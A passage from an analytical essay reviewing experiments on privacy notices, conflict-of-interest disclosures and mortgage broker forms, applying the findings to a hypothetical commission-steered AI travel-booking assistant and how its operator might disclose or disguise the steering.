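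The remaining premise is that each reader gains too little to justify reading. This is persuasive for software licences. Bakos and colleagues note two common explanations for why people do not read them: the events a contract covers seldom happen, and a buyer cannot change the terms anyway. But a commission can affect the price of today's ticket, and the traveller can respond by looking at another site instead of negotiating. In the earlier example, even a vague notice could save her $8 on an average trip.

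But the traveller has to decide whether to read a notice before she knows what it says, so her decision depends on what she expects to gain. She may expect to gain nothing from a notice at the top of a chat, especially if she came to ask about the weather in Lisbon. If the disclosure appears beside a $600 recommendation, she can see at once that reading it might save her money. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections are therefore much stronger against an opening notice than against a sentence within the advice. Yet if a rule allowed either, Larkfare would have good reason to choose the opening notice, because fewer travellers would act on it.

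## Experiments with short, layered and label-style notices

Ben-Shahar and Schneider believe that better drafting will not make disclosure work. Researchers have tested this by shortening privacy notices, moving most of the text behind a link, or arranging it as a table. The better designs helped people who were looking for a particular fact, if it was on the page in front of them, but helped people who had come to do something else much less.

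### How a layered notice works

A layered notice begins with a summary of about one screen, which links to the full policy. A hurried reader can stop there, while a journalist or regulator can read on. The law firm Hunton & Williams popularised the format, as McDonald, Reeder and colleagues recount in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (2009). The summary's headings are standard, but each company writes its own text under them.

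By 2005 Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, IBM and JP Morgan had layered policies. Privacy commissioners in EU countries supported the format, and Australia's commissioner published a layered policy for its own office as a model for other agencies. Richard Thomas, then Britain's information commissioner, called for layered policies in response to research in which nearly 75% of participants said they would read privacy policies if they were better designed. The research is weak support for layered policies, because people overstate how much they read, as the older adults in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's experiment did.

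### What readers missed behind the link

From August to December 2008, McDonald and colleagues gave each of 749 internet users a privacy policy from one of six companies and asked multiple-choice questions they could answer by searching the text. Some got the company's ordinary policy, some got a layered notice, and the rest got a report from Privacy Finder, a search tool that turns a computer-readable version of a policy into short, standard statements. Only three of the companies had a layered notice in the experiment, so the fairest comparison covers those three.

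| Question | Correct with ordinary policy | Correct with Privacy Finder report | Correct with layered notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 94% | 94% | 78% |
| Is there a link to a form for leaving the marketing list? | 52% | 80% | 43% |
| May the company share your email address with marketers? | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| May it use your phone number for telemarketing? | 36% | 68% | 28% |

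Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Across the whole study, people took 5.7 minutes to answer the telemarketing question with a layered notice and 8.2 with an ordinary policy, but those with layered notices were more often wrong. McDonald and colleagues did not count clicks, but they concluded from the wrong answers that few of these readers went on to the full policy when the summary lacked the answer. In one summary, the only mention of cookies was that visitors could turn them off in their browser. Readers had to infer from this that the site used cookies, or open the full policy, and 31% answered wrongly.

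The telemarketing score needs careful interpretation because participants could answer that the information was not in the policy, which was sometimes true of the page they were reading. The telemarketing question was the only one on which counting that answer as correct changed whether the formats differed significantly. A participant who gave that answer had described the summary accurately but still did not know whether the company would phone her.

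Readers' accuracy depended heavily on what the company put in the first layer. One summary explained how to leave the mailing list, and 92% of its readers answered the question about this correctly. Another offered the same option through a link labelled "Web form", without mentioning the list, and only 18% of its readers answered correctly. Results also varied between the standard reports of two companies with identical practices. In one report 79% of readers found the link, compared with 51% in the other, apparently because the first company had repeated it at the end.

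Privacy Finder normally puts some detail behind links, as layered notices do. The researchers knew from earlier testing that people rarely opened those links, so for this experiment they put the whole report on a single page. Its advantage over the layered notices may therefore be partly that readers could see everything without clicking.

People who used layered notices also gave theirs a higher rating for being easier to understand than most policies, 4.8 out of 7 against 4.4 for the other two formats. They did not notice what they had missed, much like the volunteers who felt well informed by a consent form they had partly misunderstood.

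### Tables modelled on food labels

A nutrition label lists the same facts in the same place on every packet, so shoppers learn where to look. Kelley, Cesca and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University applied this idea to privacy policies in *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010). Their table has a row for each kind of personal data and a column for each use, and the colour of each cell shows whether the company uses that data in that way. They also made two short versions, a smaller table and a text version. They compared all three with ordinary and layered policies in an online experiment with 789 people. IGERT's *Standardized format for privacy policies* summarises the experiment.

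People who had the standardised formats found information faster and more accurately, and disliked the task less. Crompton (2010), a former Australian privacy commissioner, reports in *Better Formats for Privacy Notices* that the researchers concluded the food-label table was best. But a table alone is not enough. McDonald and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to present a whole policy as a grid of icons and colours, which did not improve comprehension. Kelley and colleagues combined their formats with some consumer education.

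American banks use a similar table. The model financial privacy form, which federal regulators adopted in 2009, lists the reasons a bank might share a customer's data, with one column for whether this bank does so and another for whether the customer can limit it. The form grew out of consumer testing by the Kleimann Communication Group. According to McDonald and colleagues, the group's 2006 report found that subheadings and standard formats made the notices dramatically more readable. The report also suggested that readers need some background to understand how a practice affects them, and the form opens with a short explanation of why banks share data. A traveller who reads "pays commission" may likewise need to be told how the payment affects the advice.

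### How much a notice can leave out

In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2016), Gluck, Schaub and colleagues ran three online studies to test whether privacy notices for fitness wearables could leave out what people already know. Most people know that a fitness tracker counts their steps, but they do not expect the company to share the data. A notice that omits step counting should therefore let readers give more attention to the data sharing.

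The short notices did inform people, but shortening them further did not help. When a notice left out the practices people expected, they were sometimes less aware of those practices and no more aware of the ones that remained. Gluck and colleagues call this surprising. One explanation is that people could already take in an entire short notice, so removing lines did not help them take in the rest. Emphasising the good or bad implications of a practice made no difference either. These results suggest that there is little benefit in cutting a notice that is already short.

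### Simpler notices that changed nothing

Participants in all these studies knew they were there to look at a notice. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) instead tested notices on people who believed they were taking a health survey, which asked sensitive questions about sex. Each participant saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice. Some versions followed the "best practices" for clear drafting that lawmakers and interest groups recommend, and some had a warning box listing the data practices that people least expect. Neither technique improved comprehension or made people more careful about what they revealed.

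Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such disclosures are useless. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, he and his co-author worried that readers would distrust a result the two of them had expected, so they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data. This gave some of the protection of preregistration.

Testifying to Congress the next year, Ben-Shahar (2017) said that simplified privacy disclosures will have no effect on the behaviour of consumers or companies. The experiment is evidence for the narrower claim that simplifying this notice did not matter. Because it compared versions of the notice with one another, it does not show whether people would have behaved the same way with no notice.

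Some people react to a notice, but not necessarily to its content. In *Now that you mention it*, Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues (2017) found that people disclosed less about themselves after reading about companies' privacy practices than when privacy wasn't mentioned, even if what they read was positive. If travellers reacted the same way, a booking company that announced "No airline pays us" might make them warier than a rival that kept quiet about its commissions. The honest company would then have less of the incentive to publish that the unravelling argument depends on.

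### Fifteen seconds and a change of reference point

In *Uninformed Consent*, Adjerid (2018) found that a simple notice of weaker privacy protection could lead people to disclose less, as intended, but that small changes distorted or removed the effect. In one experiment, people compared the protection with what they had seen just before. They disclosed more if it had improved and less if it had worsened, although the actual risk was the same. In another, a 15-second delay between the notice and the decision was enough to cancel the effect. A related article, *Gone in 15 seconds* (2013), warns that simple framing or misdirection can weaken or control a notice's effect.

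A company could use either effect without saying anything false. If Larkfare announced that the number of airlines paying it had fallen from six to four, regular customers might relax even though the assistant steered them as strongly as before. It could also disclose the commission and then ask the traveller whether she wants a window seat and how many bags she has, so that she reaches the payment page well over 15 seconds after the disclosure.

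Adjerid described a third effect at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Privacy Research and Best Practices* (2016). People were 56% more likely to use protective options called "privacy settings" than the same options called "survey settings". The wording of the link to a second layer probably matters in a similar way. A traveller has more reason to follow "Which airlines pay us?" than "About this assistant".

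### Why the experiments disagree

Participants in the McDonald and Kelley studies were searching the notice for the answer to a question, so their scores measure how well a format works for people who already want to know something. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants wanted to get through a survey. If most of them skimmed every version, simpler wording had no chance to help, although only a record of what they read could confirm this. The label studies therefore probably overstate how much a table above Larkfare's chat box would help travellers, who are looking for a flight and have no question about commissions.

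The studies also differ in whether readers could compare companies. Course slides from the University of Chicago describe experiments in which people shopped online with their own credit cards. The researchers paid them a fixed amount and let them keep what they did not spend. Search results showed ratings of each shop's privacy practices, and many people paid more to buy from a shop with a better rating. Because they spent real money, this is stronger evidence about behaviour than a quiz. They also saw the ratings while choosing between shops and could act on them with one click. In the health survey, by contrast, participants saw a single notice and could respond only by withholding answers.

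McDonald and colleagues likewise expect standard formats to help more when people compare several companies, or once they have learned the layout. For booking assistants, this would mean a common label where every company states, in the same place, who pays it and how often it recommends a paying airline's flight over a better one. Larkfare could not produce this benefit alone, because a traveller who saw only its label would not know whether four paying airlines was many or few.

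A commission can cost the traveller money today, whereas the harm from sharing an email address is uncertain and comes later, if at all. The privacy experiments may therefore understate how strongly she would respond to a notice about commissions if she read it.

### A layered notice for the travel assistant

Larkfare's first layer should hold whatever would change a booking, on the assumption that most travellers will never open the second. With invented names for the four airlines, it might read:

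> Airlines pay us for some recommendations. Tamar Air, Corvo, Brightwing and Nordal pay us when you book their flights. We usually recommend them even when another flight would suit you better, so check another site before you book with them. *Who else directs this assistant?*

This notice is 45 words long, slightly shorter than the original. Unlike the original, it names the airlines and gives a rough idea of how strong the steering is. The question at the end links to the second layer, which would cover Orrin's rules, the order of priority, the airlines the assistant searches and its refusal to predict delays.

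| Fact | What a traveller would probably believe if it were only in the second layer |
|---|---|
| Airlines pay Larkfare | The recommendations are neutral |
| The names of the four airlines | Any recommendation might be a paid one |
| The assistant searches only certain airlines | It has compared every flight |
| Orrin's rules outrank Larkfare's | Nothing that affects this booking |
| It will not predict delays | It might, until she asks and it declines |

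In the earlier worked example, even a vague notice gave the traveller most of the benefit of a full one when searching was easy. Moving the mention of the payment behind the link would therefore hurt such a reader far more than moving the airlines' names there.

The list of searchable airlines is a harder case. A traveller who doesn't know about it could miss the cheapest flight even when the assistant recommends an airline that pays nothing. The first layer's advice to check elsewhere covers only the four airlines that pay. Larkfare could add the six-word sentence "We do not search every airline." Gluck and colleagues' results suggest that a sentence this short would do little harm to the rest of the notice.

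A full second layer would still be worth publishing. Hintze's *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* argues against replacing long statements with short forms. A reporter checking whether Larkfare ranked flights as it claimed would need the details that a traveller skips.

### Disclosure at the moment of a recommendation

Adjerid's delay experiment is a reason to put the main fact beside the recommendation, so the traveller has no time to forget it. Privacy researchers call this a just-in-time notice. Campus Technology's *Research* (2016) gives their usual example, a phone app that explains its use of location data when it first needs the user's location rather than during installation. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a review of ways to present terms and privacy policies, lists just-in-time explanations, summary tables and layering among the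 promising techniques.

The experiment *Bolder is better* compared three ways of showing people short privacy notices in an app: behind a click, on a separate screen, or within the app's existing screens. People remembered more from the notices they could see without clicking, especially when the notices described risky practices. The experiment tested only recall, so it doesn't show whether people understood the implications of the notices or would have acted on them.

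For Larkfare, a just-in-time notice could be the sentence about the $30 commission and the flight that costs $60 less. The first layer could then shrink to "Airlines pay us for some recommendations. We tell you each time." If no notice appeared, the traveller could also infer that no airline had paid for that recommendation, provided she remembered the rule and Larkfare kept to it. The notice has to appear before she has chosen a flight, as the ratings in the shopping experiments did, because on the payment page she would have to reverse her decision to benefit from it.

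None of these experiments tracked how people respond to repeated notices as they receive advice, so they do not show whether the traveller would learn to skip the disclosure. The privacy studies also used text on a page, whereas an assistant could soften its own disclosure in the next sentence, for instance by praising the paying airline's punctuality.

### Prototypes that show the system prompt

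HassanNejad's *ReaLLM* presents a prototype that shows the system prompt inside the chat. Users can open the full prompt, and a side panel points to the parts that may be influencing the current reply. In effect, the full prompt is a second layer, and the panel is a just-in-time notice drawn from it. If the traveller received the $600 recommendation, the panel could display "recommend partner airlines first" next to it, so she wouldn't have to search the full prompt for the relevant line.

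A second language model writes the panel's explanations, which adds to the cost of every reply. That model can only estimate which lines influenced the answer. It could pick out the partner-airline line when the flight was the best one anyway, or miss that line when the assistant chose the flight because of it. HassanNejad describes the prototype as a conceptual demonstration and did not test it with users, so it provides no evidence yet on whether such a panel improves users' judgment.

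HassanNejad reviews mixed evidence on other kinds of AI explanation. In one experiment, people relied too much on a model whose workings they could see, perhaps because seeing them gave a false sense of understanding. In another, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. By that reasoning, a panel that showed the partner-airline line alongside the $540 flight would help the traveller more than one that showed only the line.

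Designers could put the same facts in an "AI facts" label modelled on the one for food. The label would suit facts that stay constant between conversations, such as the names of the developer, the operator and the paying airlines, while the panel would cover what affects a particular reply. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's null result came from people who were busy with something else, so researchers testing the label or the panel should include users who have a trip to book and do not know that the study is about disclosure.

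HassanNejad also asks how users could verify that a disclosed prompt is complete, and warns that partial disclosure might be worse than none. If Larkfare moved its preference for partner airlines from the prompt to the search tool, the panel would have nothing to flag, and a traveller who had learned to rely on the panel would assume that nobody had paid for the recommendation.

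## Experiments that disclose a human adviser's conflict of interest

An adviser can change her advice if she knows that the client has seen a warning, whereas a company's privacy practices stay the same whether or not a particular customer reads about them. In the best-known experiment, advisers exaggerated about twice as much when clients knew how the advisers were paid, and the clients' guesses became less accurate. Later experiments found other ways disclosure can backfire, and some conditions that prevent it. Patients mostly want to know about the financial interests of doctors and researchers, but seldom act on the information.

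### The jar of coins

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the procedure in full. The 147 participants, students at Carnegie Mellon University, each played either adviser or estimator for six rounds, with jars worth from $10.01 to $27.06. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter shuffled the suggestions and handed them to the estimators. The estimators then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away before guessing.

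Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, less for a worse one, and nothing if they were more than $5 off. Some advisers earned money on the same scale. The others earned more the further the estimator's guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. In only one of the two groups with this conflict, estimators saw a note about it in large bold type below the suggestion. Advisers also earned a bonus for privately recording an accurate estimate of their own, which let the researchers compare what advisers believed with what they suggested.

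| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
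| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict inflated their suggestions by just over $3, and those with a disclosed conflict by just over $7. (These figures leave out one adviser's suggestions of one cent and $4,000.) Estimators who saw the note disclosing the conflict guessed $6.02 below the advice on average, compared with $3.35 when the conflict was hidden. This extra $2.67 was too small to offset the $4 increase in the advice.

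Estimators made significantly larger errors with disclosure. They also earned 34 cents less per round, and their advisers earned 36 cents more. Each group had at most 27 people in each role, and both differences in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

The true average value of the jars was $18.16, so the guesses made with disclosure were almost exactly right on average. Individually they were less accurate because they were more scattered, which is understandable, since estimators learned from the note which way the advice was biased but not by how much. The students tended to undervalue the jars, and inflated advice partly corrected this. Cain therefore also measured errors against the private estimates of the advisers who were paid for accuracy. By this measure, disclosure significantly reduced estimators' earnings, from $1.89 to $1.42.

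Cain's second experiment, with 261 people, replaced the coins with four houses near the university, which were easier to value and had sold for about $190,000 on average. Estimators had a photograph, a map and a description of each house, and kept the same adviser for all four. Advisers also knew what similar houses had sold for. Their suggestions averaged $236,137 when their conflict of interest was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, which tended to make their guesses more accurate. But the advice was worse, and Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

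### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners discount too little

An adviser may strategically exaggerate more after disclosure because she expects the listener to discount her advice, as in the ticket example based on Crawford and Sobel's model. She may also feel less guilty about exaggerating. Most professionals care to some degree about the people they advise, but a biased suggestion can seem fair once the client has been warned. Cain and colleagues call this moral licensing. The coin experiment could not separate the two motives. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports two further studies that examined both and showed that they can lead advisers to give more biased advice.

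Listeners have trouble because a number they have just heard pulls their own estimate towards it, even when they know the number is unreliable. Psychologists call this anchoring. Cain cites an experiment in which mock jurors heard a plaintiff ask for either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median award was $15 million in the first group and $50 million in the second, although the judge had told the jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

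Cain and Moore also tested whether a warning makes people less influenced by a suggested answer. They asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. One group read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, a second that it came from someone who wanted a low one, a third that the number was random, and a fourth that its source "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Each group had only about 28 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, students who knew which way someone was trying to influence them should have been able to correct for it easily.

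Listeners may also misjudge how conflicts of interest work. Cain argues that most people picture deliberate dishonesty, whereas much of the bias is unconscious. A client who is sure her adviser is honest may therefore see no reason to discount the advice. Many patients accept that payments might influence doctors in general, but few can imagine them influencing their own doctor.

### Following advice that one distrusts

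People may follow advice even when they recognize that it is biased. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh for *The Burden of Disclosure* and paired advisers with strangers choosing between two dice lotteries. Lottery A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred it. Some advisers would get their own roll of the dice only if the chooser picked lottery B. The chooser saw the full list of prizes and decided while the adviser watched.

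When the adviser had no conflict, 93% of choosers took lottery A, the better one. The share who took lottery B was 42% when the adviser had a hidden conflict and 76% when the conflict was disclosed. Little of this increase came from advisers recommending B more often, since even among choosers who were advised to take B, the share who took it rose from 53% to 81%. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser.

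Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure sounds like a request for a favour. The required wording probably strengthened the effect, since advisers had to write that they would get nothing if the chooser took lottery A. Some choosers may also have been generous, though disclosure isn't meant to prompt generosity. Judging by what people in the pilot would have paid for the prizes, a roll was worth about $5 in lottery A and $1.75 in lottery B. A chooser who took lottery B therefore gave up about $3 so that a stranger could have a roll worth $5.

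Across six experiments, the pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, and when either the adviser or the chooser did not know that the other knew about it. It was also weaker when the chooser could change her mind later and when she could decide in private.

People may also comply because they do not want to seem distrustful. If a patient declines a referral after the doctor mentions a referral fee, the doctor may think that she is accusing him of bias. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, played 112 people a recording of a doctor who recommended joining a clinical trial. Some heard him add that the drug's manufacturer would pay him a fee. On a five-point scale, the disclosure raised worry about appearing to think him biased from 2.41 to 3.13 and lowered trust from 4.02 to 3.68. People's stated likelihood of following the advice barely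 changed, so a study that measured only compliance would have missed both effects. Sah and colleagues suggest that distrust and social pressure cancelled out, but both may have been too weak to change a decision.

In a larger experiment with 785 people, some heard about the payment from the doctor and others read about it on a sheet from the receptionist. The worry was smaller among those who read the sheet. A legal requirement for the doctor to disclose made little difference. In another experiment, the size of the conflict also made little difference.

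### Contrary results

Advisers in the coin experiment were anonymous and had no reputation to lose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) ran a version with coin jars in which advisers had to consider their reputations. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Other experiments have produced results more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, say some of them suggest that feedback, penalties or professional norms reduce the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has an earlier result to defend, but the distinction is useful for AI advice, because a steered travel assistant rarely needs to lie, so the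 traveller may never catch it saying anything false.

Feedback did not help estimators in the coin experiment. They found out the jar's true value after each of the last three rounds, but they earned slightly less in those rounds than in the first three. However, three rounds is a short time to learn.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that disclosure changes what advisers do. Deck and Tracy cite a study in which a Massachusetts law requiring disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, whereas moral licensing would be expected to increase them. It is hard to say whether patients benefited, because prescriptions of cheap generic drugs fell as well as those of branded ones. A federal disclosure law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. In another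 study, of states that published the payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, while those who had accepted more than $100 received more. Publicity may have deterred some doctors from accepting small payments without deterring those who received large ones.

Disclosure can also make an adviser more persuasive. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and so trust the blogger more. This happened less when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant. A hurried traveller might similarly conclude that a booking company with four airline partners must know the industry well.

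### What patients make of a researcher's financial interest

The Conflict of Interest Notification Study (COINS), a five-year American project, tested whether people understood a disclosed financial interest, which was rarely tested with the consent forms discussed earlier. Its researchers began by looking for wording that patients could follow. In *Developing Model Language for Disclosing Financial Interests to Potential Clinical Research Participants*, Weinfurt, Allsbrook and colleagues (2007) showed draft descriptions to 16 focus groups. Few participants understood a brief statement such as "Researcher holds a patent", and many needed to talk over even the longer versions. Some who understood the words could not see why the information mattered to them.

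The researchers therefore included the consequence of a financial interest in the final text. If a trial researcher has equity, meaning an investment, in the company whose product is being tested, the disclosure states that this person could gain or lose money depending on the results. In interviews about a late draft, eight out of ten patients could restate the disclosures accurately.

COINS researchers then tested the wording on 3,623 people with diabetes or asthma, who each read about an imaginary trial with one of five disclosures. Nearly 30% of those who read about equity were unwilling to join, according to Duke Health's *Knowing Doctor's Financial Interests Doesn't Deter Clinical Trial Participants*. The figure was 25% for a general statement that the researcher might benefit, and 20% for payments that covered the cost of running the study. A third of the patients said the disclosure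 made them trust the researcher or institution less, though some trusted them more. Everyone read a disclosure, so this experiment cannot show how patients would have reacted without one.

Researchers took 470 people with coronary artery disease through a simulated consent process for an imaginary trial by telephone. One group heard that the lead researcher had invested in the sponsoring company (the equity group), another heard that the company paid the study's costs for each patient, and a third heard nothing about money. The equity group was significantly less willing to take part than either of the others, and trusted the researcher less. Disclosing the payments for each patient had no significant effect on trust compared with disclosing nothing. *Taking stock of financial disclosures* (Weinfurt, 2008) reports that ten people in the equity group refused on the spot, compared with one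 in the rest of the sample. But people's trust in medical research before the call predicted their willingness to take part much better than the disclosure did.

Patients evidently responded to more than the mention of money. One who heard about the per-patient payments told the researchers, "OK, that sounds more appropriate", according to Duke Health's *Truth and Consequences and Enrollment in Clinical Trials*. This somewhat supports the idea that people discount advice more when the conflict is worse. But the test was fairly easy to pass, because the per-patient statement said the money only just covered costs, leaving almost no personal interest to worry about.

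*An Argument Against Embedding Conflicts of Interest Disclosures in Informed Consent* (Boozang, Coleman and Greenwood, 2011) points out that both disclosures also reassured patients that an ethics board and another committee had reviewed the interest and did not expect it to affect safety or scientific quality. This gave patients who read it good reason to carry on, and without it the disclosures might have put more of them off. No such committee has reviewed Larkfare's commissions.

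Duke Health's *Conflict of Interest Disclosures in Clinical Trials Need to be Clearer* reports that when COINS ended, Weinfurt concluded that patients often do not understand these disclosures and generally do not use them. The project also found that the staff who answer patients' questions were often unaware of the interests or unprepared to explain them. But a patient can understand a disclosure and still sensibly ignore it, if they believe someone else has dealt with the problem. In the interviews for *The limits of disclosure* (2006), most research participants wanted to know about financial interests, but very few said it would affect their decisions, and many assumed that institutions managed the conflicts.

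Boozang and colleagues add that people use information when they have alternatives. An investor who learns that her adviser has a stake in a company can buy other shares, but a seriously ill patient may feel that the trial is her only option. A traveller is much more like the investor, so the medical results may understate how readily she would act on a disclosure she understood.

### Vignettes and letters to real patients

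*‘You feel like you’ve been duped’* (McCartney, Metsis and colleagues, 2023) reports a British survey that asked several hundred people how far they would trust a surgeon who recommended a particular joint replacement. When the surgeon declared no interests, 95% trusted him at least moderately. This fell to 79% when he declared that the manufacturer had paid for his travel to a conference, and to 54% when he declared a patent and shares in the company. When he declared nothing and the patient later discovered that he was a consultant to the company, only 22% trusted him at least moderately.

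People punished concealment more than any declared interest. The comparison is not a clean one, because the hidden interest was also a different kind of interest from the declared ones. The differences were probably also more obvious than they would be in a clinic, because participants were answering a questionnaire about doctors' interests, most of them worked or were training in healthcare, and the scenarios grew steadily worse. A company might still take the result as a reason to disclose, but only if it expected its concealed interest to be discovered.

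The honest surgeon who had a patent lost the trust of nearly half the participants, whether or not the joint was the best one. Sah and Feiler (2020) studied this problem in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, mostly in scenarios about financial advice. According to McCartney and colleagues' summary, disclosure reduced trust even when the advice was good and the adviser's interests matched the client's. In one medical scenario, disclosure increased trust because the doctor recommended against a test that would have earned a fee.

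Real patients have reacted less strongly. McCartney and colleagues describe an American field experiment in which randomly chosen patients received appointment letters that stated their doctor's conflicts of interest. These patients knew more about the conflicts than the others did, but they trusted their doctor just as much and were just as likely to turn up. Attendance is a crude measure, since a patient can keep her appointment and still question a prescription. In another American study, patients who received a letter about their doctors' conflicts felt better able to judge the effects on their care. Trust did not change overall, but about a fifth of those who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more.

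Publishing the information somewhere else informs individuals even less. After the US government put drug companies' payments to doctors online, patients' trust in their own doctors fell by 2.7%, according to *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, but only about 3% of people knew whether their own doctor had taken payments. The fall may have had other causes, since the study was not a randomised trial. If news of the payments did cause it, most patients were reacting like the traveller who read the vague notice. In the British study, 297 people agreed to search for a named health professional's declared interests, and only five found them all.

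### Which effects to expect from an AI adviser

The advisers in these experiments were people, or recordings and text representing people, so applying the results to Larkfare's assistant is conjecture. That conjecture is better founded for some of the mechanisms than for others.

Anchoring is the effect most likely to carry over to AI assistants, because it does not depend on a human adviser. Researchers have produced it with numbers that participants knew to be random. If the assistant mentions a $600 fare first, that figure may shape what the traveller considers a normal price, even if she has read about the commission. She may also underestimate the bias because the assistant is software. If she thinks conflicts of interest come from greed, she may assume that software, which has no greed, cannot have a conflict.

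Moral licensing is less likely to affect the assistant than the managers at Larkfare. A model with a fixed system prompt will recommend partner airlines just as often whether or not a notice appears above the chat box. It might behave differently if the notice were part of the text it reads, which an experimenter could easily test by adding and removing the notice. But Larkfare's managers choose how strongly the assistant steers users towards partner airlines, and they may feel free to increase that steering once the legal department has approved a notice. They could also increase it without feeling licensed to, if they keep whichever prompt produces the most sales.

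In the earlier flight example, suppose that Larkfare adds a full and accurate notice but also makes its assistant recommend a worse sponsored flight 80% of the time instead of 60%. A traveller who ignores the notice now loses $24 on an average trip, up from $18. A traveller who reads it and spends $10 worth of time searching whenever the assistant names a sponsored flight loses $9. On these invented figures, disclosure would leave travellers better off on average only if more than 40% of them acted on it. Estimators in the coin experiment could hardly miss the warning, which was in bold type below the number they needed. Far fewer people read notices online, so an operator that felt disclosure entitled it to give more biased advice could do more damage than the advisers in the laboratory did.

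Social pressure, on the other hand, should be weaker. Someone booking a flight at home decides in private, with no adviser watching, and can usually close the window and come back later. Sah and colleagues found that privacy and the chance to reconsider both reduced the pressure to comply, so a traveller who distrusts the recommendation should find it easier to reject than their choosers did. However, some people are polite to chatbots, and an assistant that says "I earn $30 if you pick this one" in a friendly voice might still seem to be asking for a favour. If so, Larkfare should put the disclosure in a separate label beside the recommendation, so that it does not seem to come from the assistant.

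Sah and Feiler's altruistic signal could also be useful. When the assistant recommends the $540 flight, it could add that this airline pays Larkfare nothing. In the worked example such a recommendation is always correct, so a traveller would be right to trust it more. But an operator could exploit this by having the assistant recommend flights that pay no commission on cheap trips, where the operator loses little, and then steer customers towards flights that do pay commission on expensive trips, once they trust it.

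## Consumer tests and field trials of financial disclosures

In the coin experiment, clients did worse after disclosure partly because advisers changed their advice. Researchers who test financial forms fix the offers in advance, so they can measure only the reader's response. When economists at the FTC showed mortgage customers what a broker would earn on a loan, many more of them turned down the cheaper loan. Forms that stated costs plainly worked much better. Form CRS, in which American brokers and investment advisers describe their duties and conflicts, is the existing document closest to a loyalty disclosure. Many investors who tested a draft could not reconcile its main statements.

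### A cheaper loan from a paid broker

A mortgage broker finds a lender for a borrower. Each lender has a basic interest rate and pays the broker a premium for a loan above that rate. On a $100,000 loan, an extra quarter of a percentage point was worth about $1,000. The broker can keep the premium or use it to reduce the borrower's up-front charges. In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed that brokers disclose the premium, because it thought many borrowers wrongly believed brokers were shopping on their behalf. Direct lenders would not have to disclose anything, although they also earn more from a loan at a higher rate.

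Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the proposal in eight shopping malls on 517 people, nearly all of whom had taken out a mortgage before. Each person compared cost sheets for two 30-year loans of $150,000. The sheets identified the loans only by letters and didn't show whether each came from a broker or a lender.

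| | Broker's loan | Direct lender's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 5.75% | 5.75% |
| Monthly payment | $875 | $875 |
| Origination charge before the lender's payment | $4,300 | $1,500 |
| Lender's payment | −$3,100 | $0 |
| Origination charge the borrower pays | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Other up-front charges | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total up-front charges | $2,200 | $2,500 |

Two control groups saw sheets that left out the lender's payment and the larger charge above it. The other three groups saw the payment, each with a different description. HUD's original wording was "lender payment to borrower for higher interest rate". A revised version moved the payment to a second page and explained that it reduced the borrower's up-front charge. The FTC staff's version called it a rebate. All participants also compared two loans that cost the same. In the three disclosure groups, one of these loans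 came with a disclosed payment of $2,500.

| Group | Identified the cheaper loan | Would choose the more expensive loan | Recognised that the equal loans cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure (two groups) | 89% and 90% | 0% and 3% | 99% and 95% |
| HUD's original wording | 71% | 25% | 49% |
| Revised wording | 72% | 16% | 53% |
| FTC staff's wording | 63% | 27% | 57% |

When asked which of the equal loans they would take, 46% to 57% of people in the disclosure groups chose the direct lender's and only 5% to 17% chose the broker's. In the control groups, most people had no preference, and the few who had one did not significantly favor either loan as a group.

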